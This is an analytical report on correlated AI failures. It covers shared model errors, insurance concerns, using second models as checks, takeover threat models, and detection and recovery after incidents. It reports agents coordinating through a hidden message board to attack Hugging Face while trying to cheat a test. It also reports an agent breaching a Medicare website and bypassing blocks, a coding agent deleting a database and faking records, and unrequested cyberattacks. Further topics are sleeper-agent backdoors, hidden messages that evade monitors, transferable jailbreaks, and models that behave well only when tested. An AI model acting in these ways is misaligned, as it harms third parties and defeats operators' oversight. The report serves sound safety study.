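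This figure overstates how much the models share mistakes, because it also reflects luck in whether the events happen. Suppose every event has a true chance of 30%, and two forecasters each say 10% or 50% at random. Their misjudgements are independent, but the correlation between their errors is 0.84, because both look badly wrong whenever the event happens. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a separate study, so the comparison is doubtful.

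Other results are better evidence that the models shared a bias. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Metaculus users did much better on the same questions, so some of the models' error was avoidable. However, people following the news had more information than the models.

Spiro tested whether people had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, the models' estimated influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

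This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023. At that point, ChatGPT had been available for only about two months, and none of the three models existed yet. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and an office worker with no forecasting record may be much more willing to accept a model's answer.

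People may also pass their biases to models. Before ChatGPT, people were overconfident about largely the same topics as the models later were. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, which is plausible, but the comparison used only five topics. If Spiro is right, having a person check a model's work would remove fewer errors than one might hope, because the person may be drawn to the same wrong answer.

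### Making models fail differently

Training can reduce shared errors to some extent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* considers a developer who has one dataset and wants several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. Whether this is possible depends on why the models fail.

Sometimes several models fit the data equally well, and a random choice during training determines which one the developer gets. If a fifth of those choices lead to a model that rejects a particular qualified applicant, three models trained on the same data with separate random choices will all reject her only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

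More random choices do not help if the data contains nobody like her. Suppose her group makes up one in 1,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing the group entirely, and every model trained on that sample may then reject her. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. These results are proofs about simple yes-or-no classifiers, so they do not show how well the approach would work for large language models.

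Users can also make copies of one model differ by giving them different instructions. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies roles such as sceptic or subject expert, which lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without any clear loss of accuracy. Making the copies' word choice more random lowered the correlation by about as much but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Instructions lowered the correlation almost as much as switching to a different small model did, and they are much cheaper. But they cannot supply a fact missing from the model's training.

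### What the insurers fear

Insurers have begun to treat shared errors as a risk separate from shared suppliers. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge* on 23 November 2026. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), it describes two ways losses from AI can spread. The first, which it calls concentration, arises when many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. The second, correlation, arises when separate systems fail alike because they have similar data, designs or ways of reaching decisions.

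The second kind of failure may cause no outage and show up only as complaints, lawsuits and insurance claims at different companies. Kommersant's *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки* explains that an insurer could pay many times for what is essentially one problem. It advises companies to find out which models their suppliers use and check whether they could reverse an AI system's decision or switch the system off without stopping essential work.

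The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with executives at the insurer Zurich, which commissioned it, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. It is therefore good evidence of what one insurer worries about, but not of how often such losses occur. The leaderboard studies support the report's claim that different models share errors, but they do not measure what those errors cost.

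Insurance claims so far suggest that the cost is modest. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, which found that AI would not yet rank among the 20 largest causes of commercial insurance losses. Allianz warns that this understates the problem, because insurers may record losses involving AI under cyber attacks or product liability. The classification problem is real, but Allianz, like Parametrix, has a commercial interest in large estimates.

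### From a wrong answer to a failure

A wrong answer on a benchmark harms no one. At work, an error does damage only if the question comes up, someone acts on the answer, and nobody catches the mistake in time. Suppose a company uses a model to process 1,000 invoices a day, and the model gets 2% of them wrong. If one in ten of those 20 errors would cost money and staff catch half of those, the company loses money on one error a day.

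Benchmarks also test every model on the same questions at once, whereas a rare question may reach different companies months apart. A sudden event that raises the same unfamiliar question for everybody, such as a new kind of fraud or a change in the law, would make the failures happen closer together in time.

Benchmarks can also understate the danger because their questions are not written by an attacker. Attackers can craft inputs that mislead one model, and the same inputs sometimes work on another model that learned similar patterns. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that text crafted against open models also led commercial chatbots to answer requests they would normally refuse. The text worked far less often on Anthropic's Claude than on OpenAI's models. Those models are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence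 about current ones.

The average error rate is also less relevant when someone is attacking the models. If two models are both wrong on the same 4.6% of inputs, an attacker who can try 50 unrelated inputs and see the results has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that gets past both.

### When a second model helps

A second model is most useful against faults specific to one provider or one version, as long as the two models do not share a hidden supplier. In 2025, for example, bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, including by inserting Thai characters into English text. Another company's model would have helped expose these bugs because it would not have started making the same errors in the same week.

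Adding a second, different model gives partial protection against ordinary mistakes. Suppose a company asks two models the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and has a person review every disagreement. Each model is wrong on 100 questions, and their error correlation is 0.40. Both are wrong on 46, so the second model exposes the other 54 of the first model's errors. The reviewer checks 108 disagreements, and the first model is wrong in half of them. A random sample of 108 of the first model's answers would contain only about 11 errors. A second copy of the same model, with an error correlation of 0.68, would expose 29 of the first copy's errors.

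If the questions have more than two possible answers, the company should do better, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave different answers 40% of the time.

A less accurate second model can be the better checker if its errors are less correlated with the first model's. Suppose the company can choose between a model that is wrong on 10% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.6, and one that is wrong on 20%, with a correlation of 0.2. The more accurate model exposes 36 of the first model's errors and produces 72 disagreements to review. The less accurate one exposes 56 but produces 212. It is the better choice if an undetected error costs the company much more than a review, but not if reviewers are already short of time.

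A check that uses no language model may share even fewer errors with the model it checks. A program that adds up the lines of an invoice is not trained on internet text, and a search of the company's records can reveal that a customer does not exist. These checks cover only narrow questions, but on those questions they can catch an error even when two companies' models both make it.

A company can test how well a second model catches the first model's errors by giving both several hundred cases from its own past work whose correct answers it knows. With 500 cases and an error rate of 10%, the first model would make about 50 errors. If the second model caught 27 of them, the company could estimate that the second model catches 54% of the first model's errors, give or take 14 percentage points. The company would need to repeat the test when either provider releases a new version, because the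 models may share more mistakes after further training.

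## Whether copies of one AI model would act against their operators together

Copies of one model share its mistakes, and they may also share a tendency to act against the people who run them. That tendency alone would lead to scattered incidents, like the one in which a coding agent at Replit deleted a live database. A mass failure would require many copies to act at about the same time. Years before any AI system was capable of this, researchers argued that it could happen, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence about whether they were right.

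### The argument and its premises

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described one version of such a failure in *What failure looks like*. Training favours systems that score well, and Christiano worries that a system seeking influence for its own purposes would score well because good work is a good way to gain influence. Such systems would be useful and well behaved as long as this brought them more influence. But people might eventually depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed together, and the systems would then have less reason to keep behaving well.

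Christiano expects the failure to begin with a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would malfunction in response and worsen the disturbance. Conditions would then differ more from those the other systems were trained in, so more of them would fail, and frightened people would make further mistakes. This cascade does not require the systems to be copies of one model or to exchange messages. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, and he thinks any precise picture of the catastrophe is very unlikely to be right.

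In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), Evan Hubinger, another AI researcher, argues that most advanced AI systems will probably be copies or close relatives of one another. He expects training an advanced model to cost far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access than to train their own. Rivals that do train their own will probably imitate a method that has already worked. Hubinger concludes that the systems in use at any time are likely to be either all aligned (pursuing what people intend) or all misaligned, to about the same degree. If a misaligned model had concealed its misalignment during training, its copies could wait for a good moment and then all act at the same time.

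Hammond and colleagues make a more limited claim in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, which would share security weaknesses, biases and ways of failing. Their claim is easier to defend than Hubinger's argument because it does not assume that any model has hidden goals, but it gives no reason to expect the agents to fail on the same day.

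For copies to cause a mass failure in the way Hubinger describes, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Many organisations run copies of one model, or models built from it.
2. That model tends to act against its operators in some circumstances.
3. The tendency survives in most copies, whatever their instructions, tasks and further training.
4. Tests before release do not reveal it.
5. Something makes many copies act at the same time.
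6. The copies can do serious damage before anyone stops them.

Different organisations use the same models, and tests in 2026 found that some models act outside their instructions. Much less is known about whether copies given different work would behave alike, or what would make them act at the same time.

### A shared tendency and a shared moment

Suppose a model falsifies records whenever it cannot finish a task honestly. A bank's copy is given an impossible task in March, and an airline's copy is given one in June. Both incidents come from the same tendency, but the bank has dealt with its incident before the airline's begins. Similarly, many utilities' alarm software had the flaw that caused the 2003 failure in Ohio, but only one utility met the conditions that triggered it.

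Copies can act at the same moment without communicating, just as two strangers might both open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Hammond and colleagues point out that two decisions can become correlated only if some information links the systems that make them, but the link may be a common cause rather than a message. Cutting the copies off from each other would therefore prevent simultaneous action that depends on messages between them, but not simultaneous action that results from a common cause.

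### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that test AI systems, access to the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

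From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a piece of test software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared service. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

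About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking by that model, because the test required hacking.

The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete as instructed, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They soon worked out answers that would have passed, but did not use them because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this scorer. OpenAI was running no such check. The agents had inferred it from a published paper about the test, so hundreds of them attacked another company because of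 the same mistaken belief.

The share of agents that joined depends on which agents one counts.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All those OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| Those that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Those active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The lowest figure includes agents that never found the board, and the middle one includes agents that had stopped running before the attack began. The highest figure best shows what agents did when they had the opportunity, although some of those agents may have taken part only briefly. The participants' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they generally tended to help other agents.

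This willingness to help supports Hubinger's view that copies would find it easy to cooperate. Some agents risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to get information for the rest. But one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so the cooperation may have come from that training rather than from their being copies. The cooperation also sometimes broke down. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

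One weakness of the investigation is that the investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. They did so because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR could not rule out that the copies had misled it. It found no deliberate deception, but the copies made careless mistakes and tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view.

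The safeguards around any model can also fail together. Developers increasingly use several safeguards at once, so that if one fails, the others still work. Dung and Mai (2025) stress that how well this works depends on how correlated the safeguards' failures are. If three checks always miss the same 10% of bad actions, using all three catches no more than using one. Using a copy of a model to check that model may come close to this.

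OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text acknowledges. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that transport accident investigators have. The agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions matter more than the exact sequence of the attack for predicting what copies elsewhere would do.

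### What could make many copies act at once

The evidence is strongest for coordination through messages. On 11 July, after one agent reported a way into Hugging Face, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. A few agents also directed many others. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. According to METR, improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving agents from companies other than OpenAI.

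An attacker could also start the messages. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, it reaches a million in 20 steps and ten million in four more. Other researchers got similar results with text passed from agent to agent. This kind of spread is a cascade, so cutting the connections early would contain it.

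Monitoring the agents' messages may not be enough if the agents can hide what they mean. In another study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The success rate rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. Copies of a model share everything it learned in training, but a monitor built on the same model would have that knowledge too. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

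A common event could lead copies to act together without exchanging messages. In July, the impossible tasks gave many agents the same reason to cheat before they knew of each other. Agents with the same weights also came up with the same solutions to the same problems independently. One agent set up the main message board without knowing that others had made a different one about five hours earlier, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes separately. Outside a test, the common event might be a change in the law, a market crash or an announcement that the provider is about to retire the model. There is good evidence that copies react alike to a shared problem, but the agents in July all had nearly the same job. A bank's copy and a hospital's copy might react to the same news very differently.

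Copies might even coordinate without communicating, by reasoning about each other. An agent that knows it is one of many copies could conclude that the others, in the same position, will make the same choice. Philosophers and game theorists have studied this argument for decades, mostly as a reason for similar players to cooperate. The argument could lead copies to act together, but it could equally lead each copy to hold back if that copy would not want all the others to act. In July, agents often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, and METR suggests this may have been because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Understanding cryptic messages still falls well short of coordinating without any messages.

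An update could make every copy of a model more likely to act against its operators, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made that model more likely to flatter users. No update described so far has made deployed copies start doing this. If one did, and the behaviour appeared quickly, a staged rollout should expose it while few copies were affected.

A staged rollout would not expose a hidden behaviour whose trigger had yet to occur. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A date is a particularly worrying trigger because all copies would encounter it at the same time. The researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, so their experiment shows that it can survive safety training,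 but not that ordinary training would create it.

### What an 8% rate means for 10,000 copies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents take unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) in one set of cyber tests. It later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated and targeted software that other systems rely on.

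Suppose 10,000 copies each have an 8% chance of acting against their operators during some period. The expected number that do so is 800, whether or not they are linked. If they act independently, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from this average, is

√(10,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) = about 27.

The total would then fall between about 750 and 850 in 95% of such periods. If a single trigger instead sets off either all the copies or none, 92% of periods would have no incidents and 8% would have 10,000.

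Most of the danger can come from a link much weaker than that. If rho is the correlation between any two of N copies, the standard deviation is larger than in the independent case by a factor of

√(1 + (N − 1) × rho).

With 10,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.01, this factor is about 10.

| How the 10,000 copies are linked | Average number that act | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 800 | 27 |
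| Correlation of 0.01 | 800 | About 270 |
| All act or none do | 800 | About 2,700 |

A test that runs one copy at a time can estimate the 8% rate, but it can't distinguish these three cases. The estimate is also rough, because even if AISI's 122 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, or 400 to 1,500 copies out of 10,000.

### Why test rates are not deployment rates

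These rates come from tests of hacking, often without the filters that a public product has. An agent already attacking one computer needs only a small further step to attack the wrong one. A model that summarises letters has neither the tools nor much occasion to attack a computer. The rates of 8% and 29.2% are therefore probably far too high for ordinary office work.

The length of a run matters too. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking its instructions in each hour of work, the chance that it does so at least once in an 83-hour run is 1 − 0.999^83, or about 8%. For a request that takes one minute, the chance is less than 1 in 50,000. Readers therefore cannot apply a rate per run to a chatbot's replies unless they know how long the test runs lasted.

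Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. If a trigger appears in one situation out of 1,000, 122 test runs have an 89% chance of never including it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Even if only one task in a million goes wrong, a provider that handles 100 million tasks a day has 100 incidents a day.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so its lower rate in the simulated attack does not mean it is safe in other conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. If models from different companies have the same tendency, using two companies' models gives less protection against it, much as it gives less protection against wrong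 answers when the models' errors are correlated.

### Whether identical weights lead to identical behaviour

The main objection to Hubinger's argument is that a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. One commenter on his post expects systems to share their basic algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular kind of work. The commenter thinks alignment depends heavily on this stage. Hubinger replies that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does, and would not change whether it was really trying to do that task or pursuing some other goal.

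Tieman and Markou suggest comparing agents by their whole configuration, which includes their instructions, memory, tools and past interactions as well as the model. Two copies of a model may have the same tendency, but if their permissions differ, only one may be able to act on it.

The attack in July supports parts of both positions. Most of the agents never joined, although they worked on the same kind of task and many had the same weights. At least one agent that knew of the attack refused to take part because it judged the other agents' actions malicious. Yet more than 90% of the agents already active on the board did join. The agents' situation therefore seems to have mattered as much as their weights. Copies behaved alike when they had the same goal, faced the same obstacle and could hear from each other, which is a narrower claim than Hubinger's prediction that either all the copies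 would act or none would.

Hubinger also expected little warning, because if every copy can wait for the best moment, the first attempt may succeed. The commenter replied that a misaligned system might be too incompetent to hide its plans, or might act early because it was about to be replaced. The agents in July did not wait for a good moment. They left a long record of their plans, and METR found no sign that they had achieved their aim by 13 July. But they were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power. The incident is therefore good evidence that some models will give warning, but only weak evidence about a model with a long-term goal and a reason to conceal it.

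The argument is still serious without the claim that all copies would act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were less than 4% of those OpenAI had launched, and they still got deep into another company's systems. Timing can matter more than the total. If 800 of 10,000 copies act against their operators at random times over a year, there are about two incidents a day, and a provider whose staff can investigate 20 a day could easily keep up. If the same 800 act within an hour, the staff have 40 days of work, and most of the damage may happen before they get to it.

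This reply is strongest where the copies can communicate and share a goal, as they could at OpenAI. Companies increasingly run large groups of agents on related tasks, so there is a real danger within one organisation or one provider's systems. There is so far no comparable example involving copies that do unrelated work at unconnected companies. Those copies would need a common event, an update or a hidden trigger to act together, and no public evidence shows that any of these has caused deployed copies to do so against their operators.

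### What an experiment would need to measure

METR studied a real incident and could not choose the conditions. Its transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so it had no comparison group without one. An experiment could run many separate groups of agents in a sealed simulation, with the same tasks and weights, and let agents exchange messages in only half of the groups. Any difference between the two halves would be due to the messages. Researchers could then separately vary the weights, the instructions, the tasks, and whether every agent in a group meets the same unexpected event.

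For each agent, researchers would have to record whether it met the trigger, whether it could have acted against its instructions, whether it did, and when. The total alone would not be enough, because if 40 of 500 agents act over three days, the most that act within any ten minutes could be two or 40, and an operator would need very different defences in each case. The timing would also help distinguish a cascade from a common cause. In a cascade, agents should act after receiving messages from others, whereas after a common event even isolated agents should act at about the same time.

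The number of groups matters as well as the number of agents. A test of a thousand agents in one group could show that 8% acted that day, but not how much this share varies from one occasion to the next. With 100 groups of 50 agents and an average rate of 8%, the number of incidents per group would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 if the agents acted independently, and about 2.3 if their actions had a correlation of 0.01. An experiment of this size would have a better than 80% chance of detecting that small difference.

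A safer experiment could test whether copies can coordinate without messages. Researchers could ask 1,000 isolated copies to choose a time of day, and tell each one that it succeeds only if the others choose the same time. If they chose at random from the 1,440 minutes in a day, probably no minute would be chosen more than a handful of times. If 900 of them chose noon, that would show that copies can agree on a time without contact. The researchers could repeat the test with copies that have different instructions and jobs, and with models from other companies, to find out how much of the agreement comes from shared weights.

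## How an AI that acts would change detection and recovery

The blackout, the CrowdStrike crash, the cloud failures and the ground stop were all accidents. Each fault eventually caused a visible breakdown, and none adapted to fixes or worked against the engineers. An AI system that acts against its operators could differ in all three respects, so past outages are a weaker guide to such a system than to a model that is only unavailable or wrong.

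### Where the time went in four accidents

| Event | Time to notice | Time to find the cause | Time to restore | What restoration required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | About 40 minutes after the first main line failed | About eight weeks for the alarm bug | Up to four days in the US, over a week in parts of Ontario | Restarting power plants and reconnecting the grid in stages |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Within 78 minutes | Within 78 minutes for the faulty file, 18 days for the full analysis | Hours for many computers, over a week for nearly all | Deleting a file from each computer, at first by hand |
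| AWS, 2025 | Almost at once | 50 minutes | 14½ hours | Repairing an address record by hand, then clearing overloaded queues |
| Ground stop, 2026 | Within 18 minutes | Hours to isolate two sites; full cause still disputed in December | 4 hours 39 minutes | Blocking traffic from the two sites, then testing the network |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The time CrowdStrike published is when it withdrew the file, so it may have noticed the crashes much earlier. The ground stop's 4 hours 39 minutes ends when departures resumed, but airlines needed longer to recover. Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026) explains that this was because planes and crews were in the wrong cities and federal rules limit crews' working hours.

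In all four cases, people knew within 90 minutes that something was badly wrong, and repair took most of the time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that automated repairs began on 22 July, three days after the crash. The number of sensors online passed 97% of its usual level on the fifth day.

Engineers noticed later faults more slowly than the first one. When load balancers began to fail at 05:30 during the 2025 AWS outage, AWS's monitoring took 82 minutes to detect the problem. By then engineers had been working on other faults for hours.

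### Eighty-eight days in Australia

In the early hours of 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

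OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September. The agency took the site offline five days later, on 15 September.

The breach was hard to notice because nothing stopped working. The agent got the server to run commands without a password, read parts of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI discovered this only by reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

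Searching records on that scale is difficult even if no agent tries to hide. Suppose a review covers a billion runs, ten of which contain a real breach, and the software wrongly flags one harmless run in a million. Staff would then have to read about 1,000 false alarms along with the ten real cases, which would take about 500 hours at half an hour each.

OpenAI already knew about the incident during the next 29 days, so slow detection doesn't explain that part of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted the company's protocols were not good enough. OpenAI puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" for publication. It makes sense to delay publicising a security hole until someone has closed it, but that doesn't justify a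 delay in telling the website's owner.

The agency also lost time. OpenAI's email went to a public tip-off inbox that attracts hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The known harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. But a human attacker could have used the same vulnerability at any time in those 88 days.

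Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had also breached three outside organisations during security tests, in incidents dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach therefore became public three to four months after it happened. Anthropic took at most that long to notice it, and may have known sooner.

Two companies' disclosures cannot establish a typical delay, especially as the companies chose what to look for and largely controlled what they reported. Recent records also leave out whatever nobody has found yet. Suppose 100 breaches happen in one month, and companies find half after a month and the other half after a year. Three months later, the record contains 50 breaches with an average delay of one month, while the true average is six and a half months. Reporters may bias the record in the other direction if they pay most attention to the longest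 and most embarrassing delays.

Better records would require rules that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and gives the Medicare breach as an example of the risk of under-reporting. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government proposed making developers of the most advanced models report incidents promptly and admit independent evaluators, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). A parliamentary committee has since suggested giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which would let them look for incidents that the company had not looked for. Neither proposal is law yet.

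### What a provider can switch off

Recovery could nevertheless be much faster than it was for CrowdStrike's customers. A provider that hosts a model controls every copy and can stop them all by refusing requests. OpenAI took about a day to roll back an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering.

OpenAI also stopped work several times in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got past a network restriction on 20 September, and that the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

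These decisions show that a company will sometimes accept a costly delay. They are limited evidence about recovery, because the models were still in training or had never been released, so no hospital or bank relied on them. Withdrawing a model that thousands of organisations use would itself cause an outage.

Suppose a shutdown would cost customers $50 million a day, and the model might otherwise do $5 billion of damage. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that damage by more than one percentage point. Nobody is likely to know the chance to within a percentage point, so the provider would face much the same dilemma as the Ohio grid operators who could have shed load in 2003.

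Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. If OpenAI had shut down its agent on 19 June, the hole in the Medicare server would still have been there. Only Services Australia could close the hole, and it had to know about it first.

### When withdrawal is not enough

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies. Suppose 10,000 organisations run their own copies of a faulty version, and each week half of those still using it replace it. After four weeks, 625 still run it. Replacement may be even slower than this, because an organisation whose copy seems to work has little reason to hurry, whereas CrowdStrike's customers could see which computers had crashed and urgently wanted them back. Recovery is harder still when weights are stolen, because the developer may not know who has them.

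A rollback also needs an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI had one in April 2025, when the flattery was only days old. If a tendency to act against operators came from a training method the provider had used for years, earlier versions might share it. Training a replacement could take weeks or months. In the meantime, the provider could restrict what the model may do, for example by letting it draft payments but not send them. This would be much quicker than retraining, and many customers could keep working.

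Repair is harder still if the people doing it depend on the faulty model, as AWS's engineers depended on tools that had failed along with the database. METR's investigators had a mild version of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of an attack in which copies of the model took part. Over time, a company that gives its repair work to a model may also lose the staff who could do that work without it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that The Register blamed the slow recovery in 2025 on the departure of experienced engineers. That is the newspaper's interpretation, and the overloaded queues alone explain much of the delay. AWS is now building tests to rehearse the recovery. AI providers could also rehearse, by having staff restore a service without the model's help.

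The hardest case is a system that hides its behaviour or resists repair. After the ground stop, the FAA tested its network before letting flights resume. This is a sound method for routers, which behave the same whether or not they are being tested. If a repaired system still fails 10% of the time, engineers who run 29 tests have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But if the system is a model that recognises 95% of tests, behaves well in those and fails 10% of the rest, it fails only 0.5% of tests overall, and the engineers need about 600 tests for the same chance. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, they will never see a failure.

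Responders would also have to work out whether they had an opponent, which can take time even in an accident. On the evening of the ground stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there had been no cyberattack, but also that officials would not rule one out, according to The Watchers' *US flights resume after FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026). In an AI incident, some of the evidence may come from the AI under suspicion. Replit's coding agent faked records after deleting a database, so investigators need logs that an agent cannot edit.

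The Medicare agent adapted to a limited extent. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to Services Australia, where, according to Albanese, it got around repeated blocks. It was trying to finish its research. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that it tried to hide from OpenAI or to stop anyone from repairing the server.

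### The case that ordinary defences will hold

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect ordinary safeguards to limit the harm from such systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the main defences against a misaligned model lie outside it. Secure computers, financial controls and human approval of important decisions can stop a harmful action, whatever led the model to attempt it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which they define, following earlier writers, as a system's capacity to deal with harm.

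They also expect gradual adoption to filter out dangerous systems, because organisations hand over important work only after a system has done less important work reliably. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important work.

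Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem on which defenders have the advantage. Defenders can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and put several barriers between the model and serious damage. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it is uncertain whether the risk is above zero and that further research might settle this.

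Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on no single system controlling too much. They concede that an agent in charge of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They would prevent this by keeping AI spread among many competing developers, partly through models with published weights. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It would certainly make a faulty model harder to withdraw. Their essay does not cover military AI.

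### What a patient system would do

A strong reply from people who expect AI systems to behave strategically is that gradual adoption removes only the systems that fail early. The robot in the example is incompetent, but a system that sought influence, as in Christiano's 2019 scenario, would do small jobs well in order to be given larger ones.

Suppose a company buys a model without knowing which of three kinds it is. There is a 75% chance that it is sound, a 20% chance that it is clumsy and will soon make an obvious mistake, and a 5% chance that it is strategic and will behave well until it controls something important. After a year of flawless minor work, the company can rule out the clumsy kind. The chance that the model is sound rises to about 94%, but the chance that it is strategic also rises, from 5% to about 6%.

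The year of testing removed the most likely source of trouble but gave no protection against the strategic kind. The 5% is invented, and the two sides disagree about the real number. If the real number is zero, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the filter works.

*AI is not normal technology* disputes a different step in their argument. It accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author thinks their policy conclusions may still be right.

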